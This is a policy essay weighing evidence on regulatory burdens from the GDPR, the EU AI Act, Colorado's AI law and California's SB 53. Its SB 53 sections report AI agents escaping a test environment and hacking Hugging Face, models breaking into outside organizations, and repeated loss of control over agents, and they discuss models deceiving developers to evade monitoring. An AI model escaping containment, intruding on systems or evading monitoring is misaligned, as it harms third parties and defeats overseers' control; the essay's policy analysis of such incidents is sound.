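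Jia and colleagues report that venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. Google, Amazon and Facebook all became dominant long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so it can't explain why Europe didn't produce them. Data protection law could still have played a part, because the EU had a weaker version from 1995.

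Bradford is explaining a gap between Europe and America that has existed for decades, while the economists are measuring a change after May 2018. Europe's capital markets and bankruptcy laws did not suddenly get worse that month, so they can't explain the fall in deals. That fall also came too late to explain the older gap. The GDPR could therefore have reduced investment even if repealing it would still leave Europe far behind. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which Jia and colleagues cite, blamed both weak venture capital and the regulatory burdens that young firms face.

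The two explanations also interact. Europe has few large funds of its own, so its startups need foreign money, and foreign investors reacted most strongly to the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman therefore expect a country that relies on foreign investment to lose more from strict rules than a country that exports capital. The United States has a deeper venture market, so the same law would probably do less damage there.

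Regulation can change what people invent as well as how much. Most of the evidence comes from environmental policy. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could lead firms to develop cleaner technology. The GDPR may have had a similar effect. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the law to 44% afterwards, although it had already been falling. The law was meant to make apps less intrusive, but none of these studies estimates the value of privacy to compare it with the costs.

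### What carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR binds millions of firms and makes data, one of their main inputs, more expensive every time they use it, while a light rule on frontier models binds a handful of companies and doesn't restrict their data, chips or computing power. A company writes one safety plan whether its model has a thousand users or a billion. The fall in storage and computing under the GDPR is therefore very weak evidence about the effects of a light rule. It would be stronger evidence about a law that capped the computing power used in training, because firms that can't easily substitute one input for another use less of both when one is restricted.

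The finding about fixed costs does apply to AI rules. A safety plan that costs $2 million would be a heavy burden on a startup but only 0.4% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. This is a good argument for a high threshold like the one in SB 53, and a reason to worry about any later amendment that lowers it, since the largest developers could afford the new costs much more easily than their smaller competitors.

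A high revenue threshold could discourage growth as the French employee threshold does, but staying under it would require a larger sacrifice. A French firm can stay at 49 employees by not hiring one person, while an AI company with $490 million in revenue would have to turn away paying customers. If its revenue were growing by half each year, it would give up $245 million to avoid a cost of a few million. The computing threshold is easier to stay under, because a developer can end a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations. The rule would deter further training only if complying cost more than that training was worth, which is unlikely for a company competing to have the best model.

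Uncertainty may carry over to AI regulation more than the GDPR's other burdens. The GDPR was expensive partly because firms couldn't tell what would satisfy a regulator, and SB 1047's duty of "reasonable care" had the same weakness. A duty to publish a plan and report incidents is much clearer, since a company can usually tell whether it has done so. Small companies could still be affected indirectly. Startups waited for the big platforms to decide how to comply with the GDPR, and a startup that builds on someone else's AI model would similarly suffer if the developer withheld the model for legal reasons.

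The timing of the GDPR's effects is useful for judging newer laws. The abstract of the published venture capital study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its enforcement in 2018 than afterwards. A muted investor reaction when a legislature passes an AI law is therefore weak evidence that the law is harmless. A sharp reaction in the first months of enforcement would also be weak evidence of lasting harm, because some of it may fade as companies learn what regulators expect.

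On the whole, the GDPR is a better guide to application-level AI rules, because they also reach ordinary businesses of every size. Opponents have a reasonable case when they cite it against those rules, which include much of the EU AI Act. The same studies offer much less support for opposing a disclosure rule that covers a few very large developers.

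## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI Act: duties postponed or rewritten

In 2024 the European Union and Colorado each adopted a broad AI law that applied mainly to businesses selling or using AI applications. Before the main duties took effect, the EU postponed them and Colorado replaced its law with one based on notices. Economists could compare firms before and after the GDPR, but they can't yet do that for these duties. The debate over their cost therefore relies on forecasts, and people often quote the best-known ones without stating their assumptions.

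### Two kinds of duty in the EU Act

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems for recruitment, credit checks, life and health insurance, education, law enforcement and migration. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, also counts as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. An organization that uses the system has fewer duties, such as making sure that competent people oversee it.

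The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Google train. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws.

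These duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, while the high-risk duties mostly regulate particular applications of AI. The cost figures opponents most often quote cover only the high-risk duties.

### Where "17%" and "€400,000" come from

Both figures originated in a study for the European Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated the cost of five requirements for an average AI system, which they assumed was worth €170,000. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They estimated that the tasks would take 343 hours a year in total, which came to €10,977 at €32 an hour. Additional staff, security tests and purchased data raised the total to €29,277, or 17% of the system's value.

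The 17% figure is for a company that does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues reduced it to 11% by subtracting the cost of what companies would do anyway, but they didn't measure what companies were doing. They assumed that existing practice could save at most half the cost, applied that full saving to the IT industry, and ranked other industries by how intensively they used data.

The estimate could also be too low. When the researchers used the same €32 an hour to estimate certification costs, most experts at their workshop thought the rate was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it would raise the 17% to about 24%. The study also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and it did not estimate the cost to a company of waiting for certification before launching a product.

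The Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of the think tank ITIF, used the study to produce a much larger figure of €31 billion over five years. According to Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the costs would also cut AI investment by almost 20%. The €31 billion seems to come from the original study's yearly estimates. The totals below add up those estimates for 2021 to 2025, using the faster of the study's two forecasts of AI market growth.

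| What the total includes | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, ignoring what companies already do | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, subtracting what companies already do | €24.2 billion |
| Only high-risk systems (assumed to be 10%), subtracting what companies already do | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus the cost of certification | €4.4 billion |

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the research institute that led the study, made the same diagnosis. Mueller had apparently erred by giving companies no credit for existing practice and, far more importantly, by applying the high-risk duties to every AI system in Europe.

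Mueller reasonably questioned the 10% figure, which was only an assumption. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, while Mueller counted sectors worth about 35% of the economy. That count is too broad because the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, CEPS says the Act covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Even if 35% of systems were high-risk, the last total in the table would rise only to about €15 billion, half of what Mueller claimed.

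The figure of €400,000 has a much narrower basis. It applies to a hypothetical company with 100 employees that launches one product and has no quality management system (documented procedures that an outside body audits). Renda and colleagues took the numbers from Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who based them on the rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 experts who answered a survey at their workshop found his numbers the most realistic. Setting up the system, having it audited and getting the first product approved would cost between €193,000 and €330,050. Upkeep, mostly the cost of one full-time employee, would add €71,400 a year, bringing the first-year total to between €264,400 and €401,450.

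CEPS unfairly complained that Mueller had probably just added the two upper figures together, since the study does the same addition. CEPS's better objection is that only some companies would pay the full amount. A company that already had a quality system would pay about €189,000 to €246,000 in the first year, and a second product would add €13,000 to €37,500 in one-off costs. Mueller calculated that €400,000 would take 40% of the profits of a business with €10 million in turnover. That is about right for the first year, but in later years the upkeep would take about 7%.

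According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff went further and said it would be "misleading" to count the cost of the quality system at all, because most companies that make AI systems already have one. The study supports this for established makers of medical devices, but it also found that many software-only companies were having to certify a quality system for the first time, which is a real cost for a small startup.

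The European Commission's own estimate was lower still, at a one-off cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per application to meet the requirements, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* points out that the Commission relied on the study but excluded some of the costs the study counted. The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board also gave the impact assessment a negative opinion, so the official figure deserves some suspicion too.

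Later publications have repeated these numbers without their assumptions. DataGuidance's headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, applied the 17% to all AI investment. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) were more careful in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, writing that compliance could cost "as much as" €400,000 and add up to 17% to the development costs of affected projects. But they didn't mention the assumption that the company had no quality system, and they applied the €400,000 to AI models as well as systems. A €31 billion figure appeared again in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. If that is Mueller's figure, the five years it covered had ended before the high-risk duties applied to anyone.

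None of these numbers is a sensible guide to the cost of a rule on frontier models. The study's 17% covers a few hundred hours of work and some security tests for a system worth €170,000. Most of that cost would not grow in proportion to the training budget, so it makes no sense to apply 17% to a model that costs $100 million to train and conclude that compliance would cost $17 million.

### The EU postpones the high-risk duties

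The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were waiting for technical standards on how to comply, and the standards were late. *Making digital regulation work*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, reported that standards bodies were planning about 35 standards and would not finish most until the end of 2025 or early 2026. A company needs six to 12 months to implement one standard.

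The Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready first and that the EU was not backing down from the rules, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same article mentions lobbying by large American and European technology companies. The late standards and the lobbying could both have influenced the decision.

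Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that EU governments approved the law on 29 June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, and the Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models since 2 August 2026.

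Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. That fairly describes the new dates, but the Omnibus also reduced some costs. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers have to register less information. Companies with up to 749 employees that also stay under a financial limit now get the simpler documentation, adapted quality systems and lower fines that the Act had reserved for small and medium-sized companies. The quality system is the largest part of the €400,000 estimated in 2021, so that estimate may be too high even for the small companies it describes.

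The delay put companies that had prepared for August 2026 at a disadvantage to competitors that bet on a postponement, because they spent money on compliance earlier than they had to. Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then limit improvements to the product. The new dates also don't depend on whether the standards are finished, so the duties could again be due before the standards are ready.

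Opponents can fairly cite the postponement as evidence that the EU set a deadline before companies had the means to meet it. The delay is weaker evidence that the duties themselves cost too much, because companies have not yet had to comply with them.

### Does the Act burden American companies more than Chinese ones?

In September 2026, ITIF returned to the competitiveness objection, this time with a foreign law as the burden. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, argues that American companies carry a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of Europe's AI. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones 0.03%. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the 10^25 threshold, seven are American and one is European. Chinese companies can therefore put money into research that their American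 competitors have to spend on compliance.

She also objects to the fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so its maximum fine would be $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year that Nagrath gives for its whole AI business. Such a serious legal risk could make a large company more cautious than a small one with the same product. But the 7% maximum applies only to practices the Act bans, such as social scoring, and less serious violations have lower limits.

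American companies carry more of the burden mainly because they have more European customers. A Chinese developer with the same customers would have the same duties. Chinese developers avoid the cost because they earn very little in Europe, so avoiding it gives them little advantage. American companies could leave Europe, but they presumably stay because their revenue there exceeds the compliance costs.

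Nagrath doesn't estimate the total cost or how much it would slow American research. A company with tens of billions in revenue can pay for more documentation without taking researchers off its next model. Delay would matter more, but the duties she lists for general-purpose models are mostly about documents and information.

A developer could also stay in Europe but withhold a particular model or feature. Nagrath's case is based on compliance costs and fines, not on withheld products. Withholding a model would deprive Europeans of its use and lose the developer some revenue, but the developer's research at home could continue. It would be hard to tell whether the AI Act was the reason, because data protection or competition law can also give a company reason to wait.

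Congress can't repeal a European law, so the EU AI Act is not a direct argument against American rules. It may even reduce the burden those rules add, because a developer that already keeps technical documentation to comply with it would have less new work under an American law with similar requirements.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's 2024 law dealt with AI that helps make decisions about people. According to Scott Alexander, a critic of the law who writes Astral Codex Ten, it covered institutions such as schools, hospitals and businesses. They would have had to carry out a yearly impact assessment to check whether their AI might cause "algorithmic discrimination". They would also have had to tell anyone a decision might affect that they were using AI, explain its inputs and methods, and offer an appeal against an unfavorable decision.

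Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law is based on notice requirements, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The original law was replaced before the lawsuits' legal claims or the predictions about its cost could be tested.

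To illustrate EPIC's complaint, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a screening program passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women. A rejected woman would learn from a notice that the employer used AI, but not that the program passes men 50% more often, which is visible only in the results for all the applicants. An impact assessment could reveal the pattern if the employer looked for it competently. Notice still has some value, because people can't contest an automated decision they don't know about, and it costs much less than a yearly assessment.

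### Does it matter where in the industry a rule falls?

Alexander supports light rules on developers but thinks laws like Colorado's could help China. He divides the competition into computing power, models and applications. He argues that America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power also gives it the lead in models, because a model's quality depends mostly on computing power. China's best chance, in his view, is in applications, because it already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure, and its government can override concerns about lost jobs or intellectual property. He thinks China can accept models that are a year or two behind if it puts them to work faster in factories, robots and weapons.

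A rule on developers would therefore affect the area where America has its largest lead. Alexander calculates that if the rule added 2% to the cost of training, America could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, compared with ten times without the rule. If the rule applied to applications, where China is strongest, Alexander expects that some organizations would never adopt AI, some startups would fail, and some markets would end up with one dominant company whose lawyers had made it the safe choice.

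The total cost of a rule depends heavily on how many organizations it covers. Alexander allows $25 million a year for a large developer's safety tests, so ten developers would pay $250 million a year. If 100,000 businesses each spent $5,000 (an invented figure) on an impact assessment, they would pay $500 million, and many of them would find it much harder to afford. The GDPR studies also found that broad rules can deter investment and favor large firms. Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might stop making regulated AI systems to avoid the costs.

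Alexander's argument about China is less certain. He says his account of the competition comes mostly from personal conversations. The argument also fits Colorado's law poorly, because software that screens job applicants has little to do with robots, drones or missile targeting. If a Colorado hospital adopts AI a year late, its patients and staff may be worse off, but it isn't clear how China would benefit. The argument depends on slow adoption across a large part of the economy, and a single state's law on decisions about people would probably contribute little to that.

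It applies better to the EU's rules for AI in products, which do cover machinery. Renda and colleagues estimate that manufacturing bears about 23% of the total cost, more than any other industry. These companies must also follow existing safety rules. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that makers of machines and medical devices already struggle with those costs and that there is no evidence of harm to justify tight oversight. Duplicate checks are a good reason to merge the two sets of rules. But the burden falls on companies selling in Europe, so it is better evidence about European competitiveness than about the American lead.

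Some duties are also cheaper to place on developers. Renda and colleagues note that when a developer sells the same AI system to many companies, having the developer certify it once costs less than having every buyer do so. A single certification works for facts about the system itself, such as the data used to train it, but less well for harms that depend on how people use it. A developer can test whether its model helps someone make a biological weapon, but it can't easily check how an employer's hiring process treats women when the employer chooses the criteria and the cutoff.

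Companies can also evade rules on applications in ways that can defeat the rules' purpose. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could add a person who nominally reviews an AI system's advice, then argue that the system isn't autonomous enough for the EU Act to cover. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the risk might hardly change. By 2025, Yew and colleagues had found little evidence of companies doing this, since the Act was still new.

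Defenders of application-level rules can reply that Alexander discusses the drawbacks of these laws but barely considers their benefits. He dismisses algorithmic discrimination as a poorly defined concept that makes little sense for modern language models. But an employer that screens applicants with a language model can still ask whether equally qualified men and women pass at different rates, just as it could with an older program, because the question is about results. Renda and colleagues found that bias and discrimination were perhaps the best-documented risks of AI to fundamental rights. They also reported that police and other law enforcement agencies were already using AI in more than half of EU countries.

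A law against catastrophic risk doesn't help someone who loses a job, a loan or their liberty because of a faulty system. SB 53 counts only very large harm from a single incident, which leaves out thousands of separate unfair decisions, even if together they do great harm. A light rule on developers therefore can't replace an application-level law. Whether such a law is worth its cost depends on how many unfair decisions it would prevent, which neither Alexander nor the European cost studies estimate.

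## California's SB 53: a disclosure rule for the largest developers

SB 53 is the main example of a light rule in force, so its first year can provide evidence, whereas the fight over SB 1047 produced only predictions. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Staff of the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch". SB 53 draws on the work of an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, recommended a policy of "trust but verify".

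*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the dilemma behind that policy. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act before they understand the risks of AI, but the harm may come first if they wait for proof. SB 53 therefore mostly requires developers to disclose information, which can guide later laws.

### Who has to do what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million. That figure includes affiliated companies' revenue, so a technology giant can't avoid these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

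A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a fall in a company's share price and information that people can already find elsewhere.

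| Duty | Who has it | When | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add test results | At or before a model's release | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
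| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | The same office, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers; large ones add an anonymous channel | At all times | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers |

The law's main requirement is the safety framework, in which a company must describe how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law does not specify any of the answers.

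The transparency report contains basic facts such as a model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk and state how much outsiders were involved. They can put all this in the "system card" that companies commonly publish with a new model. The report can come out on the day of release and no official has to approve anything, so the law creates no waiting period.

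Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The maximum had been $10 million before the bill's late amendments, according to a California State Assembly (2025) analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the clause on fines doesn't mention them.

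### Turning promises into duties

In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A common argument for SB 53 is therefore that it turns existing practice into law, which adds little burden for companies that already report well and makes the others catch up.

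Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards before releasing any model that passes a certain test of biological knowledge. A competitor then announces a release for next week, and a manager wants to skip the test. The safety team could only object if the policy were voluntary, but under SB 53 it can point out that skipping the test is illegal, and the company's lawyers will probably agree. The law could therefore lower risk even if no one is fined.

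Turning promises that companies had already made into legal duties keeps the cost of the rule low, but it also limits how much safety the rule adds. If every company would have kept its promises anyway, the rule changes nothing. It helps if a company is later tempted to break them, and the first accusation that a company had broken its promises came within six weeks.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop those models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded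 that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to its safety report, where it had explained that high cybersecurity risk alone did not trigger the requirement.

The accusation shows the law working to some extent, because an outsider could compare a company's published promise with its conduct and call the difference illegal. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the promise, applied it and then explained what it had meant. A court could reject that explanation, but an unclear promise is hard to enforce, and no one has reported a fine.

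The law may even encourage vague promises. A company can break the law by failing to keep the promises in its framework, but not by promising little, as long as it addresses each required topic. A careful lawyer would therefore replace "we will run this test before every release" with "we will consider appropriate tests". Competition for staff and customers, however, encourages clearer promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public assessment, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

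The fine is probably too small to deter a large company on its own. If breaking a promise saves $5 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the expected fine for one violation is at most $200,000. Most of the deterrence has to come from embarrassment, from employees who refuse to break the law, and from the risk that a violation leads to other lawsuits.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

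SB 53 is also supposed to stop companies from gaining an advantage by cutting safeguards. If one developer drops a slow test and releases its model two weeks earlier, its competitors will want to do the same. A law that binds all of them should remove that temptation. Anthropic tested this idea less than two months after the law took effect.

Anthropic, a leading developer, loosened its best-known safety promise because of competition. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the rewritten safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

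SB 53 would not have prevented the change. A developer may revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material modification. Anthropic would have broken the law only if the pledge was part of its SB 53 framework and the company ignored it while it was in force, or if the company misled the public about what it was doing. A developer can also put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, which SB 53 would not require it to follow, though the ban on misleading statements would still apply.

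The 30-day rule does stop a company from quietly deleting a promise, a practice that *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure across frontier developers. The rule matters less when a company announces the change itself. Anthropic published its new policy and journalists criticized it, but the company didn't restore the pledge, so reputation wasn't enough to protect it either.

SB 53 did not relieve the competitive pressure because it never required Anthropic's competitors to make the same pledge. A company that pauses alone for three months falls three months behind, but it would keep its relative position if its competitors also had to pause under the same conditions. Only a common minimum standard could achieve that, and it would be a heavier rule than SB 53. It would also raise the question about China again, because Chinese developers would not have to pause.

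Banning companies from weakening their frameworks would not have been a good solution. Lawyers will advise companies not to make promises they can never withdraw, and some old commitments should be dropped as people learn more about the risks. But a law that lets companies revise their promises freely can't guarantee any particular level of safety, because it holds a company to its framework only until the company changes it.

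### What the state hears about, and when

Incident reports are supposed to warn the state early. If one company's model escapes a common type of test environment, the state could alert other developers before their models do the same. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use serve a similar purpose, because a company's most capable model is often unreleased and the government might otherwise know nothing about it.

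In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations.

The law did not prevent these incidents, and it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model meets that threshold only if it causes death or injury, and other harm meets it only if it is the kind of catastrophe the law defines. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026)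 reports Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

Another category came closer to applying. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that slip out of a test environment are deceiving their developer. According to the Assembly's analysis, the late amendments had narrowed other categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Reporting therefore usually has to wait for an injury, which limits its value as an early warning.

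Even a broader definition might not have helped in July, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping.

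A broader definition would have made more difference afterwards. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 cases. Losing control of an agent doesn't always lead to an attack, and no court has tested these claims. If they are true, the state could have learned about more than 50 incidents from routine reports instead of from an investigation.

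OpenAI seems to agree that the law has a gap. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its request addresses the right problem, because reporting depends on monitoring. But monitoring has limits. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI detected an escape on 20 September within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours.

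### Employees who speak up

People inside a company are often the first to know that it has skipped a test or hidden a result. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

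SB 53's whistleblower protections could make the rest of the law work better. No inspector visits the companies, so an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a company isn't following its published framework.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the protection covers too few people. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who trains the model, and it excludes outside auditors and contractors, whom the Legislature removed from the bill shortly before it passed. This is a serious gap, since companies often hire outsiders to test their models.

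Luskin's claim that the law expects employees to wait for a dramatic disaster also seems too harsh, because an employee has to show a reasonable belief that the danger exists, not that anyone has died. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 explicitly preserves for people who report violations of SB 53. Protection is weakest for an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law.

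Little public evidence shows whether insiders have used these protections. The attorney general must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, but only from January 2027. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If the accusation is true, the law did not change the company's habits in its first year.

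### The first year's record

Developers produced the documents. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI safety testing, cites a "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53 dated December 2025, before the law took effect. The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027 at the earliest, without naming companies.

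No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by mid-November 2026. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

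Some of the allegations sound like violations of SB 53. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not comply with its own internal policies. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, while the suit asks a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. He is also seeking small fines of $2,500 against each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000.

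A few days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the older law. SB 53 has not exposed developers to many private lawsuits, because only the attorney general can sue for fines under it.

The two suits matter for the debate about burdens because a court order under a broadly worded law against unfair business practices could delay a developer far more than SB 53 does, and a company can hardly predict what a judge will consider unfair. Repealing SB 53 would not remove that danger. A clearer and stricter safety law might reduce it if courts came to treat compliance as a sign that a company had behaved fairly, though SB 53 gives companies no such protection.

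There has been no visible exodus from California either. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total. The article also says this was three times the total for all other states combined, which would make the share closer to 75%. Half the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most duties under the law.

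These figures refute the idea that a disclosure law would drive investors away. They can't rule out a small effect, because the enormous AI boom would hide it, and nobody has compared California with other states the way economists compared Europe with America after the GDPR. There is also no sign that SB 53 held back a model's release. American developers took long pauses in 2026 because of security incidents and their own safety concerns, not because of paperwork the state required.

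### "It burdens innovation"

Opposition to SB 53 was milder than opposition to SB 1047. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Anthropic supported the bill, and that OpenAI and Meta reacted politely once Newsom had signed it. Andreessen Horowitz praised some provisions but argued that the law could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies. The Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, warned that the law would encourage startups to build elsewhere.

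The text of SB 53 gives little reason to worry about startups. A company below the revenue threshold doesn't have to write a framework, and almost no startup trains a model large enough for the law to cover. A startup that did would have to publish some basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. The compliance costs fall mainly on the largest companies, which undercuts the claim that the law strengthens them.

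Senator Cruz objects to the number of state laws rather than the content of SB 53. According to Jacobs, he called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic" and argued that it could undermine American competitiveness with China. Different rules in 50 states would waste effort, but so far the states are converging. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus in California, New York, Illinois and elsewhere on published safety frameworks. A company can reuse most of the framework it writes for one state in another. SB 53 also overrides newer local rules on the same subject, and it lets the state accept a federal incident report instead of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict.

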